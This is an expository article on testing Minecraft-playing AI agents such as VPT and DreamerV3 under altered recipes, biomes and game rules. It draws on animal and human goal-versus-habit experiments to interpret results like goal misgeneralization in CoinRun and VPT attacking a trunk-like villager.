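# Robustness of Minecraft Agents to Altered Recipes, Biomes and Game Rules

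## Minecraft agents and the parts of the game that can be changed

Minecraft is a video game, first released in full in 2011, in which the player moves through a three-dimensional world of one-metre blocks, breaking them, collecting them and building with them. For about a decade, researchers have also used it to train and test agents, which are programs that receive some description of the game, often just the picture on the screen, and choose an action. Most researchers measure how far an agent gets in the ordinary game. A few first make a deliberate change, called a perturbation, such as swapping a crafting recipe, changing how blocks look, moving the starting point to a desert or delaying the controls, and then observe what the agent does.

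Researchers alter the game because skilled play has more than one explanation. An agent that regularly digs up diamonds may be seeking diamonds, or it may be repeating a practised series of actions that normally ends with a diamond in the game it trained on. The two look alike as long as the game stays the same.

### Survival play and the road to a diamond

Agent research mostly uses survival mode, where the player starts with nothing and has to find food, make tools and avoid monsters. The usual goal is to obtain a diamond or, one step further, a diamond pickaxe. Diamonds lie deep underground and players cannot mine them by hand, so an agent must first work through the technology tree, the graph showing which items a player needs to obtain others.

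| To obtain | the player needs |
|---|---|
| log | a tree and bare hands |
| 4 planks | 1 log |
| 4 sticks | 2 planks |
| crafting table | 4 planks |
| wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, a crafting table |
| cobblestone | a wooden pickaxe |
| stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks, a crafting table |
| furnace | 8 cobblestone, a crafting table |
| iron ore | a stone pickaxe |
| iron ingot | 1 iron ore, fuel, a furnace |
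| iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks, a crafting table |
| diamond | an iron pickaxe |
| diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks, a crafting table |

Some of these dependencies involve ingredients, which crafting uses up, and others involve tools and workstations, which the player only needs to have. An experimenter can alter either kind. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of several thousand Minecraft tasks, gives mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe as an example of an impossible task, and having more diamonds in sight does not make it possible.

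Players craft items by arranging materials in a grid on a separate screen. The inventory has a two-by-two grid, which is enough for planks, sticks and the crafting table. Placing the table on the ground and opening it gives the player a three-by-three grid. Position matters, so a pickaxe needs its three pieces of material along the top row and its two sticks down the middle. The player can drag each item into place with the mouse, or click a picture in the recipe book, a side panel, and let the game lay out the ingredients. If a recipe changes, a player who drags items from memory will lay out the old pattern, while the recipe book uses whatever recipes the running game contains.

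Each new world is randomly generated, so an agent cannot memorise a map. The land is divided into biomes, which are types of terrain such as plains, forest or desert. The starting biome affects how far an agent must walk to find a tree, which can be a few steps in a forest or a long way in a desert. According to the Minecraft Wiki, game time advances in steps called ticks, at 20 a second, and a full day lasts 24,000 ticks, or 20 minutes. An experienced player needs roughly the same time to reach a diamond.

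### Two kinds of agent, and where each keeps a recipe

Some agents consist of a single policy, a trained function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The best-known example is VPT, which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They first paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers the player's inputs from video. They used that network to label some 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, then trained a policy to imitate them. Finally, they trained the policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The finished policy receives a 128-by-128-pixel image and produces key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. To collect even one log, it has to hold down the attack button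 for 60 consecutive ticks, or three seconds.

VPT's network weights make certain mouse movements likely when the screen shows an open crafting table, but the model contains no explicit recipe such as "three planks, two sticks". Baker and colleagues observed their agents both dragging items around the grid and using the recipe book. An altered recipe could therefore make the dragging routine fail while the recipe book still worked, provided the new ingredients were in the inventory.

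Dreamer, a line of agents from Google DeepMind, trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and improves its policy on sequences that this model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), presents the third version, DreamerV3, which was trained in Minecraft without any human play to copy. Unlike VPT, which crafts with the mouse, DreamerV3 has ready-made crafting actions, and it receives a count of every item it holds as well as the picture. Rearranging a recipe's ingredients in the grid would therefore not affect the policy, but a new ingredient would, because the policy has learned what to collect before it calls the crafting action. The world model doesn't help at that point, since DreamerV3 picks each action directly from the policy and does not search ahead during play.

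Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), takes raw pixels as input and outputs mouse and keyboard actions. Its world model learned the game's mechanics, including crafting, from recorded play, and its policy practised only inside that model. If a recipe is then changed, the original remains in both the world model's predictions of the crafting screen and the policy's learned actions.

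The other kind of agent has two parts. A planner, usually a large language model, chooses subgoals such as "get three iron ingots", and a controller carries them out in the game. Voyager, an influential agent from 2023, has a scripted controller. Hafner and colleagues point out, in comparing it with DreamerV3, that it runs on top of MineFlayer, a software layer made for Minecraft that supplies high-level actions. Other designs use a learned controller. Steve-1, an extension of VPT that follows written instructions for tasks lasting a few seconds, could serve as one.

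In agents that plan with a language model, knowledge of recipes comes mainly from the model's training text, which includes many web guides to the ordinary game. If an experimenter changes a recipe, the planner will request the wrong materials, though the controller may still collect them correctly. The plan is in words, so the experimenter can read the mistake. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) moves recipes out of the language model entirely and into an explicit causal graph that the agent builds from what it discovers. A person or the agent itself can remove a wrong recipe by deleting an arrow from the graph. Yu and Lu also replaced action names such as "gatherWoodLog" with letters so that the names could not reveal the actions' effects.

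### Five parts of the decision problem

A changed biome and a changed recipe are both "changes to the game", but they interfere with different things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by starting from one step of play. The game is in a state *s* (every block, creature and item), the agent receives an observation *o* and produces an action *a*, and the game moves to a next state *s′* and pays a reward *r*. The probability of the whole step splits into five factors:

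$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The first factor matters on its own only at the start of an episode, because each later state results from the previous step. Any real change to the interaction changes at least one factor. Wibowo and colleagues do not discuss Minecraft, but their definitions are enough to decide most of the cases.

Biomes are part of the starting state. In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues draw the biome, the inventory and the nearby animals from a distribution over starting states. They also check that each start contains what the task requires. Any biome test needs this check, because failing to find wood where there is none does not reveal a weakness in the agent. However, a biome change usually alters more than one thing. A snowy start makes trees scarcer and also turns the whole screen white, and either could cause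 a drop in performance.

Textures, the images that the game paints onto its blocks, belong to observation. If a texture pack draws oak bark in blue, the block is still oak and still yields logs. Replacing the oaks with birches would change the blocks themselves, and so the starting state. Wibowo and colleagues count a fixed change of colour in a scene as a change of starting state unless the function from state to picture has changed. A Minecraft texture pack changes that function, so it counts as a change to observation. It also departs from VPT's training data, because Baker and colleagues deliberately preferred videos with the game's default look and excluded those that advertised "realistic minecraft".

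Recipes and physics are transition rules, which determine the next state from the current state and the action. If a wooden pickaxe required a flower as well as planks and sticks, the same clicks on the same screen would produce nothing. In the unmodified game, unsupported sand falls, but unsupported logs stay in place. If logs fell too, chopping the bottom of a trunk would bring the rest down to the player.

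Changes to action timing mostly count as transition changes, because they interfere with an action after the policy has chosen it. Wibowo and colleagues classify random noise added to a robot's chosen movements the same way. The policy factor covers how a computer runs the trained network, for example VPT with its weights rounded to a lower numerical precision, so that the same picture leads to different choices. In DreamerV3's Minecraft environment, pressing the jump key for a single tick did not trigger a jump, so Hafner and colleagues kept the key down in the background for 200 milliseconds, or four ticks. If an experimenter removed that aid after training, the policy would choose to jump as before, but the agent would stay on the ground.

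Reward is the last factor. DreamerV3's environment gives the agent one point the first time it obtains each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. An experimenter could remove the point for the diamond. This would not change the behavior of a VPT or DreamerV3 policy that is no longer learning, because neither takes the reward as an input when it acts.

An agent's success with one kind of change is weak evidence that it will handle another. Wibowo and colleagues trained several standard learning algorithms in a 30-by-30 grid world, altered one factor after 250 episodes and let learning continue for 150 more. On their adaptation score, which runs from 0 to 1, the algorithm DQN scored 0.84 when the obstacles began to move (a transition change) and 0.53 when the agent's field of view shifted by one cell (an observation change). PPO, another common algorithm, scored 0.39 on the first change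 and 0.73 on the second. Five runs per condition in a toy world are not enough to predict how a Minecraft agent will behave, but they do show that an agent that copes with new textures will not necessarily cope with new recipes.

### Frozen, still learning, or trained again

The same change to the game can be used for different tests, depending on what experimenters let the agent learn. In a frozen test, an agent trained on the ordinary game plays the changed game with no further training. This is the most direct way to find out what the agent learned from its original training, but a failure can have several causes. One is capability failure, in which the agent cannot perceive, know or do what the changed game requires, whatever its goal.

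If a flower is added to the pickaxe recipe, nothing on VPT's screen shows the change unless the recipe book is open. The first failed attempt is uninformative, because a human expert trying to make the pickaxe would fail too. The agent's next attempt is more informative, since it may drag the same planks to the same squares or try something else. However, *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) notes that VPT has access only to its last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, so an agent that repeats a useless action after ten seconds may have no trace left of the first failure.

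A second possibility is to let the agent learn during play. This measures how quickly the agent revises its behaviour and how much evidence it needs to do so. It reveals less about what the agent was disposed to do beforehand, because new experience gradually overwrites those dispositions. For this reason, Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of a change, measured before the agent learns from it, separately from the recovery. Their scheme puts agents that have fixed weights and adapt only through memory in the same class as frozen ones. This obscures an important difference for language-model agents, which typically have fixed weights but keep notes on what failed, because keeping those notes counts as learning for the purposes of the experiment.

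In a retraining test, the experimenter trains the agent, or runs its learning method, again inside the changed game, so the result describes the method. When Hafner and colleagues call DreamerV3 robust, they mean that one configuration of the algorithm learns more than 150 tasks, with fresh training for each. All ten of their Minecraft runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. This is strong evidence for the algorithm, but it does not show what any of the ten trained policies would do if the pickaxe recipe changed.

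Which part the experimenter retrains also matters. Further training of Dreamer 4's policy inside its existing world model would only make it practise the old recipe; the world model itself would need recordings of the new game. ADAM, by contrast, begins with an empty graph and fills it in by experiment, so starting it afresh in a game with altered recipes tests retraining of the graph, even though no network weights change. Its language model still has prior knowledge of ordinary Minecraft, which may have to be overruled.

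## What a changed rule can reveal about goals and habits

Psychologists had already faced the same ambiguity in rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever and eats the pellet it releases may be pressing to get the pellet, or past pellets may have strengthened the movement so much that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger it. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the action's outcome changes or when that outcome becomes more or less valuable. A familiar situation triggers a habit, which continues even when the action no longer brings the outcome or the outcome has lost its value. An experimenter can therefore distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit by changing either the value of the outcome or the link between action and outcome. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a standard test for each.

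### Spoiled food and pointless levers

Outcome devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on the value of its outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. (Such experiments usually do this by making the rat nauseous after it eats.) When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls.

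Both groups had an aversion to one of the foods, so a general loss of appetite or energy could not explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: pressing brings this food, and this food is bad. In a second experiment, Adams and Dickinson alternated the two foods within each session instead of giving them on separate days, and got the same result.

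Contingency degradation keeps the food's value the same but removes the lever's effect on whether the rat gets food. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, explains the procedure by comparing the probability of the outcome when the animal acts with its probability when the animal doesn't. Suppose that a press brings a pellet with probability 0.6. The experimenter then adds free pellets, raising their probability until a rat that does nothing is just as likely to get one. Food still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a difference, so a goal-directed rat stops. If the experimenter makes free pellets even more likely, pressing lowers the rat's chance of getting food.

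After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food that has been devalued, but after very long training they keep pressing. Dickinson's 1985 paper *Actions and Habits* explains both results by proposing that the same lever press can start as a goal-directed action and become a habit. He suggested that a highly trained rat presses so steadily that it stops experiencing how the food supply varies with its pressing. A policy trained on a single version of Minecraft is in a similar position, because the recipes never vary.

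### Practice and habit in people

Research on people gives little support to the idea that repetition dependably turns actions into habits. It therefore gives little reason to infer how an agent works from its training time alone, or to presume that VPT acts out of habit because it was trained on 70,000 hours of video.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to create habits in people through extra practice, and all five failed. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so that there was no longer any shock on that side to avoid. Longer practice did not make people more likely to keep pressing the pointless pedal. In another, people pressed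 keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100 times, yet both cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent.

Two other research groups repeated the snack experiment and also found that extra training had no effect. But most of their participants kept pressing for the food they had just filled up on, and both groups concluded that one day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome lost participants money. Most of their 107 participants stopped pressing for it, whether they had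 trained for one day or three. Apparent habits were more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions or for whom the devaluation had worked less well. The same was true when they reanalysed the two older datasets, so some of what had looked like habit was people pursuing an outcome they still wanted.

Contingency degradation has not produced the effect either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had people press keys for coins. People practised one key for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. During this training, a press paid out 60% of the time and waiting never did. In the test, a press still paid out 60% of the time, but waiting paid out 90%. In the first of three experiments, the share of available one-second windows in which people pressed fell from about 90% to 38% for the heavily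 practised key, and from 88% to 36% for the other.

At least one study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, is an exception. It used a game on participants' own phones and found that devaluation had less effect after longer training. However, the most engaged players, who got the most training and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

De Wit and colleagues point out that a devaluation test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so a person who keeps working for a worthless outcome may have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. Similarly, a Minecraft agent that keeps laying out the old recipe may have a deeply trained routine or may be poor at working out consequences, and these problems would need different repairs.

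### Changing the prize and changing the route

Dolan and Dayan associate goal-directed control with model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a learned model of the world to predict where its actions will lead. They associate habit with model-free learning, in which the agent stores a single value for each action, built up from past rewards. If these were the only two designs, outcome devaluation and a change of route would classify an agent the same way, because a model-based agent would adjust to both and a model-free agent would have to relearn by trial and error after either.

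The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, lies in between. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* gives its formula as

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, and *R*(*s′*) is the reward available in state *s′*. The matrix *M*(*s*,*s′*) holds the expected number of future visits to *s′* after starting in *s*, with later visits counting for less. The agent learns *M* from experience. To choose between options, it looks up the states each one usually leads to and multiplies the expected visits by the rewards there, without working through the steps in between.

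Suppose that action L leads to item A, worth 10, and action R leads to item B, worth 1. With one step and no discounting, the stored values are

$$V(\text{L})=1\times10+0\times1=10,\qquad V(\text{R})=0\times10+1\times1=1$$

so the agent chooses L. Now item A becomes worthless. Once the agent has registered the new reward, V(L) drops to 0 and it switches to R at its next choice, without first having to try L and be disappointed. This is the pattern that Adams and Dickinson saw in their rats.

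If we next restore A's worth and swap the routes, L leads to B and R leads to A, but the stored matrix still has L leading to A. The agent scores L at 10, chooses it and gets an item worth 1. Experience corrects the matrix slowly. If each trip moves the stored prediction a fifth of the way towards what happened, V(L) falls to 8.2, then 6.8, then 5.6. It approaches 1 but never drops below R's stored value, which is also 1. An agent that always takes the higher-valued action would therefore keep choosing L and never find the better item unless something made it explore.

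People given small problems like this one adjust to both changes, but more fully to new rewards than to new routes, as one would expect if they rely partly on stored predictions. Evidence from rats also suggests that the two abilities are separate. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures left rats insensitive to contingency degradation but still sensitive to devaluation.

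When a recipe changes, the old action stops working and another one starts to work, so a goal-directed agent can give up the first and switch to the second. This differs from contingency degradation, whose Minecraft equivalent would be pickaxes that appear in the inventory whether or not the agent crafts them.

Devaluation is harder to arrange in Minecraft. Deleting a reward does not affect a frozen policy, so the experimenter has to make a change that the agent can detect. The experimenter could tell a language-model planner that pickaxes are now useless. For a policy that sees only the screen, the closest equivalent to feeding a rat until it is full may be filling the inventory with pickaxes.

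### A wooden pickaxe made with dirt

Suppose an experimenter changes the recipe for a wooden pickaxe so that it needs two blocks of dirt instead of two sticks, along with the usual three planks. Researchers have tested recipe changes on agents that plan with language models, including ADAM and XENON, but this invented example is simple enough to predict in full. Dirt is almost everywhere and players can dig it by hand, so any agent that can chop a tree should be able to collect it. The table gives the expected behaviour of five idealised agents.

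| Agent | First attempt | After repeated failures | If it no longer needs a pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | planks and sticks | moves on to mining stone without a pickaxe | crafts as before |
| Situation-triggered policy | planks and sticks | lays out the old pattern whenever the crafting screen looks right | crafts as before, unless the change alters the trigger |
| Successor-representation agent | planks and sticks | repeats, then slowly gives up if it is still learning | stops |
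| Planner with an outdated recipe | planks and sticks | repeats, or collects more planks and sticks | stops |
| Planner that revises its beliefs | planks and sticks | tries other materials, then collects dirt | stops |

All five fail in the same way at first. The agent with a fixed sequence then walks off and hits stone with its bare hands, which eventually breaks the stone but yields no cobblestone. The situation-triggered policy reacts to an open crafting table with planks and sticks available. Because no pickaxe has appeared, the screen still contains everything that triggered the old pattern, so the policy is likely to repeat it.

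In the successor-representation agent, stored predictions link sticks to a pickaxe. If learning continues, each failure weakens the link. Here the failed action produces nothing, so its value falls towards zero and other actions eventually have higher values. But nothing in the stored matrix links dirt to a pickaxe, so the agent will discover the new recipe only by accident.

A planner with an outdated recipe behaves much like an agent acting from habit. It has the planks and sticks its recipe calls for, so it tries again to craft the pickaxe. The difference appears when the experimenter changes something else, for example by putting a finished pickaxe in a chest beside the crafting table. A planner that knows about chests can then drop its crafting plan and take the pickaxe.

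The planner that revises its beliefs can open the recipe book or experiment, but experimenting takes few attempts only if most of the old recipe still holds. If the planner has eight kinds of item in its inventory and assumes that only the handle has changed and that both handle squares take the same material, it needs at most eight attempts. If the two squares may hold different materials, there are 64 possibilities. If any of the nine squares may hold any item or nothing, there are 9⁹, or about 387 million. An agent that has the goal of making a pickaxe and has recognised that its recipe is wrong can therefore still fail because it runs out of time.

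So neither success nor failure under a changed rule shows whether an agent has the goal. A situation-triggered policy that always clicks the pickaxe in the recipe book will succeed out of habit if it happens to have picked up the dirt the new recipe needs while digging. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random may also find the right combination by chance.

The agent's behaviour between the first failure and the end of the episode is more informative. An agent is searching if it tries new arrangements that could plausibly make a pickaxe, and does so more often than in the ordinary game, where a noisy policy also occasionally misplaces a block. Repeating the failed pattern is evidence against a belief-revising planner, but we would also expect it from the outdated planner and from any agent whose memory is too short to hold the failure. Switching is the most informative of these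 measures. After the first success, the experimenter takes the pickaxe away and watches what the agent collects next. If it digs dirt and stops making sticks, the new recipe has changed its behaviour. If it makes sticks again, the success was probably luck.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also stay competent in a changed game but pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them, without further training, on levels where it was placed at random. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over pits, but they often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. This happened much less often when the coin was randomly placed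 in even a small share of the training levels.

This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a situation unlike training. Jucys and colleagues apply the term to VPT's attack on a villager that it had mistaken for a tree. Competence distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure. If the CoinRun agents had fallen into the first pit, observers could not have told what goal they were pursuing.

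The coin experiment shows that the agents were not reliably pursuing the coin. By the psychologists' standard, though, it doesn't establish whether they were pursuing the end of the level or just had a habit of moving right, because both would produce the same behavior in these levels. A level in which the only route to the end starts with a detour to the left would distinguish the two. An agent that aimed for the end would take the detour, while one with a habit of moving right would get stuck against the first wall. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent can move left competently, since its training gave it little practice.

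### How clean a test is a changed rule?

Perturbations are arguably the cleanest way to tell goals from habits, because they separate the practised action from its usual outcome. The experimenter decides what to change, can write down beforehand what a goal-directed agent and a habitual one should each do, and can run the changed and unchanged games from the same starting world. The experimenter does not need to interpret the inside of a neural network or trust a language model's explanation of its own behaviour. Adams and Dickinson, for example, got their result by comparing how much rats pressed a lever.

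On its own, an agent's success or failure after a rule change always has more than one possible explanation, so a claim about the agent's goals or habits is only as strong as the control conditions that test the alternatives.

An agent that pursues a goal with false beliefs fails in the same way as one acting from habit, as the outdated planner in the pickaxe example shows. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can repeat the test with the missing information supplied. For a language-model planner, the new recipe can go into the prompt. For a policy that receives only pixels, the experimenter can open the recipe book on the screen. If the agent now succeeds, it failed earlier because it lacked the information. If it still fails, it may be unable to use information in that form. The experimenter can check this by supplying the recipe for another unfamiliar item for which the agent has no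 old routine to overcome. Psychologists make similar checks on people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues excluded 16 of their original 123 participants because they had not learned which picture went with which reward.

An agent with a broad set of habits can pass a changed-recipe test. For example, a policy trained in thousands of versions of Minecraft, each with a different pickaxe recipe, could learn to try the next item whenever the output square stays empty. It would search without repeating itself and end up with a pickaxe, but only by responding to the empty square. One control is to use a kind of change that was absent from training, such as a new tool requirement instead of a new ingredient. Another is to combine the new recipe with devaluation, for example by giving the agent a chest full of pickaxes. If it still works through its inventory in search of the recipe, the search does not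 depend on the pickaxe's value.

This objection never disappears entirely, because for any finite set of tests, some list of situation–action rules would pass them all. The controls can make that list longer and stranger, until it includes rules that nothing in training would have produced. Habit is then a poor explanation, though still a possible one.

Unfamiliar images can disrupt an agent's perception and make it fail regardless of its goals or habits. A policy trained on ordinary Minecraft has rarely if ever seen dirt in a crafting grid, and a new biome or texture pack changes far more of the image. To control for this, the experimenter can use a sham change, which alters the game's appearance but not the rule. The experimenter keeps the original recipe, puts dirt in the inventory or the grid, and checks whether the agent can still make an ordinary pickaxe. If it can't, its failure under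 the new recipe provides little evidence about its goals. It is best to run this condition separately from the start, because using only the resulting data to work out which part of an interaction has changed is an unsolved problem, according to Wibowo and colleagues.

New surroundings can also make an agent look less habitual than it is. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale, but the habit made no such difference in a meeting room. Similarly, an agent that abandons its old crafting routine in a snowy biome may have done so only because it no longer sees what triggers the routine. The experimenter can test this by returning the agent to a familiar forest, with the new recipe still in force, and checking whether it starts using sticks again.

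## What VPT does when its surroundings are rearranged

Jucys and colleagues ran frozen tests on VPT, though without most of the controls just described. They chose VPT's finished policy because it was one of the largest and most capable agents of its kind with publicly available weights. Some tests change the starting state, for example by putting logs in the agent's inventory or a villager where a tree trunk should be. Others interfere with what the policy sees or remembers, but none change the recipes.

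### The ordinary routine

In an unmodified new world, VPT consistently goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs, then crafts and mines its way through the technology tree. It gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, diamonds in 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2%. Baker and colleagues report 2.5% for the diamond pickaxe. They also gave the task to human players, who got the three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

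VPT found diamonds slightly more often than people did, but after finding them it made the pickaxe only about one time in eight, while people did so four times in five. The gap might mean that VPT was not pursuing the pickaxe as a goal. Lack of practice would explain it just as well, because the pickaxe takes three diamonds and the policy had few chances in training to practise the last step.

VPT's stopping at four logs is similarly ambiguous. It looks like a routine that ignores the reward, because in training VPT earned an eighth of a point for each log, up to eight logs. But an agent that only maximized reward would probably stop at four too. At three seconds per log, gathering logs earns about 0.04 points a second, the same as VPT's average over a ten-minute episode (about 25 points in total), and walking to another tree would lower that rate.

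A successful run lasts between three and ten minutes, far longer than the policy's memory of 128 frames (6.4 seconds). Jucys and colleagues compare VPT to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces. To find out how the policy tracks its progress, they plotted its attention weights, which determine how much each remembered frame contributes to the next decision. The last three or four frames always had large weights, and so did a few older ones, such as the moment when a block of dirt broke or when the message for the first stone pickaxe appeared. The researchers speculate that the policy uses these older frames to identify which stage it has reached.

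The items on screen are another clue. A player who has a stone pickaxe but no iron one probably needs iron ore. VPT also still worked when items were in unusual slots, including slots visible only when the inventory is open, so it is not matching the screen against one fixed picture. All of this fits a policy whose actions depend on the current situation and the last few seconds, but a planner could use the same clues.

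### Logs that VPT did not have to chop

Jucys and colleagues wanted to know what makes VPT start making a crafting table. The trigger might be a period of chopping or the sight of a tree's top log from below. They gave the agent enough logs for a table at the start of the episode, before either had happened. On the first try, the agent ran around briefly, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went to find trees.

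The researchers had not recorded the behaviour, and it took another 500-plus episodes to capture it on video. In most of the other episodes, VPT used the logs it had been given and carried on with the task.

An agent following a rigid sequence of steps would have gone to a tree every time, so this result is strong evidence against such a sequence, but not against habit in general. In the videos that VPT learned from, players with logs and no table presumably tended to make a table next, and a policy that had learned this pattern would do the same whether or not it had just been chopping. A goal-directed agent would also skip the tree, because it already has the wood. A devaluation test could distinguish habit from goal-directed behavior. If an agent that starts with logs and a finished stone pickaxe still makes a wooden one, the materials are probably triggering the action.

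The dropped logs are weak evidence of habit because, although the agent seemed to be restoring its usual starting position, no practised routine includes throwing logs away. VPT also chooses an action at random 20 times a second, using the probabilities its network assigns, so some episodes will contain strange runs of actions. If Jucys and colleagues had stopped after the first episode, they would have had a striking but misleading result. Correcting it took a lot of computation, since each episode takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time and 500 episodes take about 125 hours.

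Another version of VPT provides more direct evidence that the available materials steer the model's crafting. Baker and colleagues trained this version on captioned videos so that they could give it written statements of intent, then presented it with a crafting window, various materials and a sentence such as "I'm going to craft a wooden axe". The sentence had no significant effect on what the model made. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the text called for a wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway, as a human player with those materials probably would.

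We would expect this if the agent were acting from habit, because the stated goal changed and the action stayed the same. But the agent may not have understood the sentence. The same model collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the text mentioned them, yet it did not respond to requests to gather flowers or hunt. A control would be to find a crafting instruction that it does follow when the materials favour no particular item.

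*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a related result from Craftax, a much simpler game with Minecraft-like crafting. The experimenters searched for a trained agent's goals using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. They concluded that the agent did not represent its goals linearly, and they could not redirect it by pushing its internal activity in the directions the probes had learned. Changing its weights worked better, so the agent may still have had something like a goal in a form the probes could not detect. But the agent's view and inventory often made the best next action clear by themselves, and under those conditions an agent could do well without any separate record of what it is trying to get.

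### Interrupted sight and erased memory

If situations trigger VPT's actions, a short interruption should do little harm as long as the situation is still there afterwards. Jucys and colleagues tested this on a sequence of frames in which the agent was facing a tree. Starting at frame 150, they replaced 128 frames with plain red, just enough to push all earlier frames out of the memory window. The red imitated a laser pointer shone into a robot's camera. When the picture returned, the probability of attacking recovered to nearly 100% within a few frames, but the probabilities for turning the camera took much longer.

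Either a habit of hitting trees or a goal of getting wood could produce this result, because the tree was still there and the agent still lacked the wood. Interrupting the agent at a stage that looks like another on screen but calls for a different action would better distinguish these explanations.

A harsher test reset the memory at every tick, leaving the policy only the current frame. The agent barely managed to reach a tree, slowly chopped a single log and never crafted anything. Seeing a tree is apparently enough to trigger some chopping, but crafting also requires memory of the preceding moments. This rules out the simplest habit account, in which each frame triggers its own response. It provides little evidence about goals, because dragging an item across a grid takes a series of mouse movements, and an agent that can't remember the last one may be unable to finish whatever it is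 trying to make. The reset may also exaggerate the damage, because it keeps the network in a state it normally encounters only in the first instant of an episode.

A small amount of information can outlast VPT's 128-frame limit. When Jucys and colleagues inserted a single picture of the inventory screen at the 50th frame, the action probabilities still differed by around 0.1% after that frame had left the window, because the network's stored activity had kept some information from it. VPT could in principle retain a trace of a failed action for longer than 6.4 seconds, though such a faint trace is unlikely to change what it does.

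### A tree or a diamond

Jucys and colleagues also started VPT with an iron pickaxe, in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. VPT usually starts by chopping a tree, but in training a diamond had earned it 8/3 of a point, about 21 times as much as a log. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

Two runs with one choice of each cannot establish a preference, because they are compatible with almost any underlying rate, from about 1% to 99%. More runs would help less than one might expect, because the scene does not cleanly separate habit from pursuit of the goal. An agent trying to make a diamond pickaxe has to visit both the tree and the ore, since it also needs two logs for the sticks and crafting table.

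The order has only a slight effect on the agent's reward. During training, a reward lost a thousandth of its value for each tick of delay, so spending 60 ticks on a log first would reduce the value of the diamond by about 6%. An agent maximising its reward should still take the ore first. The test would be much more informative if the agent also started with sticks and a crafting table, because it would then have little use for wood, and going to the tree would look like habit.

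Even then, VPT might not have one stable preference. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment and found that the agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often with no obvious reason for choosing one over another. They propose that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions. For VPT, such a feature might be the size of the tree on the screen or which side the ore is on. An experimenter would therefore need to vary the scene as well as run it repeatedly.

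### The villager under the leaves

The best-known result came from an attempt to fool the agent. Image-recognition networks often identify an object by features that merely tend to accompany it, and Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT might recognise tree trunks by their brown colour and the leaves above them. Villagers, the game's peaceful inhabitants, can wear brown. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked a villager standing under leaves, but the villager quickly ran away and the agent stopped attacking. The researchers therefore replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, held it there with four invisible barrier blocks and put leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

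They classify this as goal misgeneralization, but they also describe it as a mistake about what the villager is, which is a different diagnosis. Someone who bites into a wax apple has misidentified it but still has the ordinary goal of eating an apple. Similarly, if VPT takes the villager for a trunk, it may still have the goal its training was meant to produce, getting wood, and the failure is one of perception. It would be pursuing a wrong goal if it had learned to attack brown things under leaves for their own sake. It might also have no goal at that moment, only a habit of attacking when the screen looks a certain way.

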